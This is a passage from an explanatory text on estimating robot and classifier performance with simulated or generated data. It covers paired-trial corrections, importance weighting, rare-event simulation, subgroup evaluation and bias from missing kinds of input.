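| 70 | 49 | none | 50 | 100 |

The generator with 70 successes has the right success rate, but its results match the real ones only as often as they would by chance, so using them is worse than discarding them. The generator with 50 successes has the largest error in its average, but it is useful because it never shows a success where the robot really failed. A constant error does no harm because the correction removes it. For example, a simulator that always made a car's braking distance exactly two metres too short would be as useful as a perfect one.

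Generating more trials does little to make up for poor agreement. For the generator that had 52 successes, increasing the number of generated trials from 5,000 to a million would make the result equivalent to 112 real trials instead of 109.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a refinement that multiplies f by a weight wherever it appears in the estimate. With the best weight, the variance is

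Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and generated outcomes. A generator that agrees with reality only by chance then gets a weight of zero, and the tester loses nothing. In practice the tester has to estimate the weight from the pairs, so the true gain is a little smaller than in the table.

These formulas can be too optimistic when few pairs disagree. If all 100 pairs agree, the estimated variance of the difference is zero, but by the rule of three the two versions could still disagree in up to 3 per cent of cases.

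### SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried prediction-powered inference on a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate or in a box. Their system, SureSim, uses a physics simulator, so the results don't show how well the method works with generated video. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each real trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). The extra simulated trials used up to about 2,100 other objects from a public collection of 3D models.

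To make the pairs agree better, the team took two steps that need no extra real trials. They gave the real and simulated runs the same random seed, and they averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, since a single run can succeed or fail by luck.

They repeatedly drew 60 pairs at random and compared the resulting confidence intervals with those from real trials alone.

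| | Controller trained on one object | General controller, four starting positions | General controller, three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same cases | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
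| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

The simulator's average was too low by about 5 points in the test where it didn't help and by 6 points in the one where it helped most. The tests differed in how well the simulated and real results agreed on individual cases. The real robot nearly always succeeded from the three easier positions, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulator did not predict it. The differences between simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores, so running more simulations could not have helped.

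Based on the variances alone, the 60 pairs for the controller trained on one object could have been worth up to 115 real trials, but a 25 per cent saving in real trials makes them worth only about 80. One likely reason is that Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which are wider than the usual approximate ones. They chose these because, when they tested the weighted method of *Sim2Val* on artificial data with a known average, its intervals sometimes missed the true value more often than they should have, particularly with many simulated trials.

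They suggest trying video world models next. The WorldFailBench results are a reason to expect less from these, because the world models tested there understated how much a small change to a scene affected the result. A model that shows the same outcome for a bottle at two angles may get the average right but will match real results poorly in individual cases.

A tester can check whether a generator is good enough by running a few dozen pairs first. If the differences don't vary clearly less than the real outcomes, there is no point in generating thousands more trials.

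### Better and worse agreement

The largest reported gain comes from driving. Luo, Yang and colleagues used a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives from their sensor data, and measured how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 real drives paired with their simulations, plus 781 more simulated drives, they got an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given. Such close agreement is less surprising here than it would be for a newly generated street, because the simulator was reconstructing past drives with the same software controlling the car.

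The same team also tested a four-legged robot, measuring how accurately it kept to a commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and adding the simulator's results reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3 per cent. The team then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. However, the 50 pairs could no longer count towards the estimate, so the variance was only 6 per cent lower than with real trials alone.

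Sometimes a real trial can't be paired with a simulated one. Copying a table with two blocks into a simulator, for example, requires measuring exactly where the blocks are. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a model to predict from a photograph of the starting scene whether the robot will succeed. The researchers trained it on 5,000 simulated runs and then on 100 real ones. They also photographed 200 real arrangements of the blocks without running the robot, and used the model's predictions for these in place of generated trials. To avoid biasing the correction, they compared each real outcome with a prediction from a version of the model that had not been trained on that outcome.

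In a driving experiment with the same method, results from five earlier versions of a controller helped to evaluate the sixth. The variance of the estimate fell by 38 per cent, which is equivalent to running 1.6 times as many trials. The experiment used a simulator in place of a real road, so the gain on a real road could be different.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes a method that needs no real data from the new task. The method measures how far generated results were from real ones on past tasks and uses that difference to correct the new result. This could suit a company that tests a similar product every month, but it depends on the new task being like the old ones, which is hardest to justify for a new kind of product.

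### Importance weighting

Generated trials can give the wrong failure rate even when every outcome is right, because the generator makes some kinds of input too often. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each result by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the input's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests.

In the forest camera example, the classifier fails on half of the snowy-night pictures and on no others. Its real failure rate is 1.5 per cent, but it fails on 12.5 per cent of the tests if a generator makes the four kinds of picture in equal numbers. Snowy nights are 3 per cent of the real pictures and 25 per cent of the generated ones, so each generated snowy-night picture has a weight of 0.03/0.25, or 0.12. The classifier fails about 1,250 of 10,000 generated tests, so the weighted estimate is 1,250 × 0.12/10,000, or the correct 1.5 per cent.

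The estimate is also more precise than one from 10,000 pictures in their real proportions, which would include only about 300 snowy nights instead of 2,500. Its standard error is 0.04 points, compared with 0.12 for the sample in real proportions. That sample would need over 90,000 pictures to be as precise.

Weighting works much less well when the generator makes an important kind of input too rarely. Suppose it makes only one snowy night in 10,000 pictures, so that each has a weight of 300. In a set of 10,000 tests, there is a 61 per cent chance that no snowy night causes a failure, which gives an estimated failure rate of zero. There is a 30 per cent chance of exactly one such failure, which gives an estimate of 3 per cent. Otherwise, the estimate is 6 per cent or more. Over many sets of tests, the estimates average out to the correct 1.5 per cent, but a single set never gives an estimate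 close to it. If the generator never makes snowy nights, there are no failures to weight, and the estimate is always zero.

Statisticians often check whether a few very large weights dominate the result, but this check can also fail. If the sample happens to contain no snowy nights, all the weights are close to 1, so none dominates. A better check is whether the weights average about 1. Here they would average 0.97, which shows that 3 per cent of real use is missing from the sample.

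That check requires knowing the weights, and nobody knows the exact frequency of a particular photograph. Testers can instead estimate the share of each kind of input from a random sample of real ones, or train a classifier to tell real inputs from generated ones and convert its confidence into a weight. The classifier method fails if generated pictures carry traces that no camera leaves, because the classifier will then recognise nearly all of them and their weights will be close to zero.

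### Rare-event simulation

Deliberately generating a kind of input more often than it occurs in reality is useful when failures are very rare. Suppose a car crashes whenever, and only when, the vehicle ahead brakes extremely hard, which happens on one trip in 100,000. A tester would need to simulate about ten million ordinary trips to see 100 crashes. If the simulator instead includes such braking on one trip in ten, a thousand trips are enough. The tester then weights each crash by 1/10,000, so the estimated crash rate is still one in 100,000. This is a simple form of *rare-event simulation*.

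A tester who doesn't know even roughly what causes crashes can use a method called *splitting*, which needs only a measure of how close each trip came to one. The tester simulates 1,000 trips, keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash, and generates 1,000 new trips that come at least as close as those did. After several rounds, the tester multiplies the share of trips kept in each round by the share that crash in the last. If a tenth of the trips are kept in each of the first four rounds, and a tenth of those in the fifth crash, the estimated crash rate is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. This takes 5,000 trips instead of millions. The new trips must include each kind of near-crash in the same proportion as the simulator would normally produce it, or the estimate will be wrong.

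O'Kelly and colleagues used importance weighting in 2018 to estimate the safety of a simulated self-driving system. Badithela and colleagues, who include O'Kelly, point out that the real distribution of environments is hard to model in a simulator, which can bias the results. In the braking example, if such hard braking is ten times as common as the tester assumes, the estimated crash rate is a tenth of the true rate, however many trips the tester simulates.

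A hundred paired trials can't correct this, because they will almost certainly include no crashes. Luo and colleagues state that their method estimates averages, and that rare and severe failures need separate tests.

### Small groups and different populations

A test set can be large enough overall but include very few people from some groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) presents *3S Testing*, an early proposal for this problem. The method trains a generator on the test set itself, uses it to make many more examples from the small group, and measures the system's accuracy on those.

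Although the generator has no information beyond the test set, it can learn from everyone in the set how, say, age and income are related, and apply this to a group with only a few members. If the relationship is the same in that group, the estimate can be better than one based on the few members alone. If it isn't, the generated people will resemble the majority too closely.

The team worked with tables of medical and financial data. On census records, they compared performance estimates for combinations of two characteristics, such as race and sex, with results from a much larger set of real people. The average error was about 12 percentage points with generated data and 20 with the ordinary test set. The 20-point error is higher than expected, because they included only combinations with at least 100 people, where chance alone should produce an average error of 4 points or less. The size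 of the improvement may therefore depend on something particular to this comparison.

The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the generator. Across five racial groups in the census data, estimates from two of the three generators were off by 16 to 38 points on every group. Estimates from the best generator were off by 3 points or less on four of the groups, but by nearly 18 points on the second largest. That group made up 9 per cent of the test set, or about 190 people, and testing the system directly on those people would have given a standard error of less than 4 points.

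Van Breugel and colleagues also tried to predict how well models would work in a different country. They trained a generator on American prostate cancer patients, then gave it a few facts about British patients, such as their ages, and had it fill in the rest. The estimated accuracy was off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points for the unadjusted American data and 18.0 points for American data resampled to match the British patients, which amounts to importance weighting. They explain that weighting makes estimates noisy where there are few patients to weight. Their method assumes that American and British patients who match on the known facts are alike in other ways, and this assumption failed when they knew only one fact.

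They recommend training several generators and using the spread of the results as a margin of error. When a group had fewer than ten examples, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, which they interpret as a sign that the tester needs more real data. A narrow spread is less informative, since generators trained on the same test set can all make the same mistake.

Later studies found that generated data can help estimate performance on small groups, though not always. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, generated intensive-care records for 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. Their best generator gave a more accurate performance estimate than a small real test set for 72 to 84 per cent of the groups, depending on the task and hospital data. Two other generators did so for only 44 to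 72 per cent.

In a study of chest scans, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found that generated images gave more accurate estimates of a classifier's performance than real images for small groups, but less accurate estimates for larger ones. They scored the classifier's agreement with the true diagnoses on a scale where 1 is perfect. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the estimates from generated images were off by 0.08 on average and those from real images by 0.18. For larger groups, the average errors were 0.18 with generated images and 0.07 with real ones. Each patient supplied about 90 images, so 1,500 images correspond to only about 17 patients.

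In both studies, the generator's training data overlapped with the large real set used as the ground truth, so it was trained on far more examples of each small group than the small test set contained. A tester would not have that extra data, so the studies don't show that a generator trained only on a small test set would do as well. A separate classifier also identified the age group of the generated chest scans correctly only about a third of the time, with five groups to choose from, so some images may not have represented the intended group.

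### Kinds of input missing from the sample

Paired trials correct wrong outcomes on inputs drawn from the deployment distribution, but they can't make up for kinds of input that are missing from the sample.

Suppose a kitchen robot succeeds 78 per cent of the time at dry tables and never at wet ones, and 10 per cent of the tables it will meet are wet. Its success rate in use will be 70.2 per cent. If the pairs and the other generated trials include only dry tables, the estimate will approach 78 per cent. More trials of either kind will make the tester more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

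Including wet tables in the pairs isn't always enough. If the 5,000 other generated trials have only dry tables, even a perfect generator gives the wrong answer. It shows success at 78 per cent of them, the pairs all agree, the correction is zero, and the estimate is still 78 per cent. In general, the estimate is wrong by the following amount, on average:

average of f over the generated trials − average of f over the deployment distribution

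SureSim may have had this problem, because its extra objects were not a random sample of the real ones. For the general controller with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models would be ideal, but it doesn't exist yet.

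The tester can avoid this error by starting the generated trials from a random sample of real situations. This takes much less work than running real trials, since the tester only has to photograph each table, as in *X4Val*. Luo, Yang and colleagues note that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations instead, which would bias the estimate unless the tester corrects for it with weights.

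If wet tables are also missing from the photographs, they remain part of the missed mass, and the tester must allow for any result on them, as in the bound for a clean run. With a missed mass of 10 per cent and a success rate of 78 per cent on everything else, the success rate in use could be anywhere from 70.2 to 80.2 per cent, before adding the ordinary margin of error. A few real trials on wet tables would narrow this range far more than thousands of extra generated trials. If the tester wets 20 tables and the robot fails at all of them, its success rate on wet tables is probably below 14 per cent, and the range shrinks to between 70.2 and 71.6 per cent.
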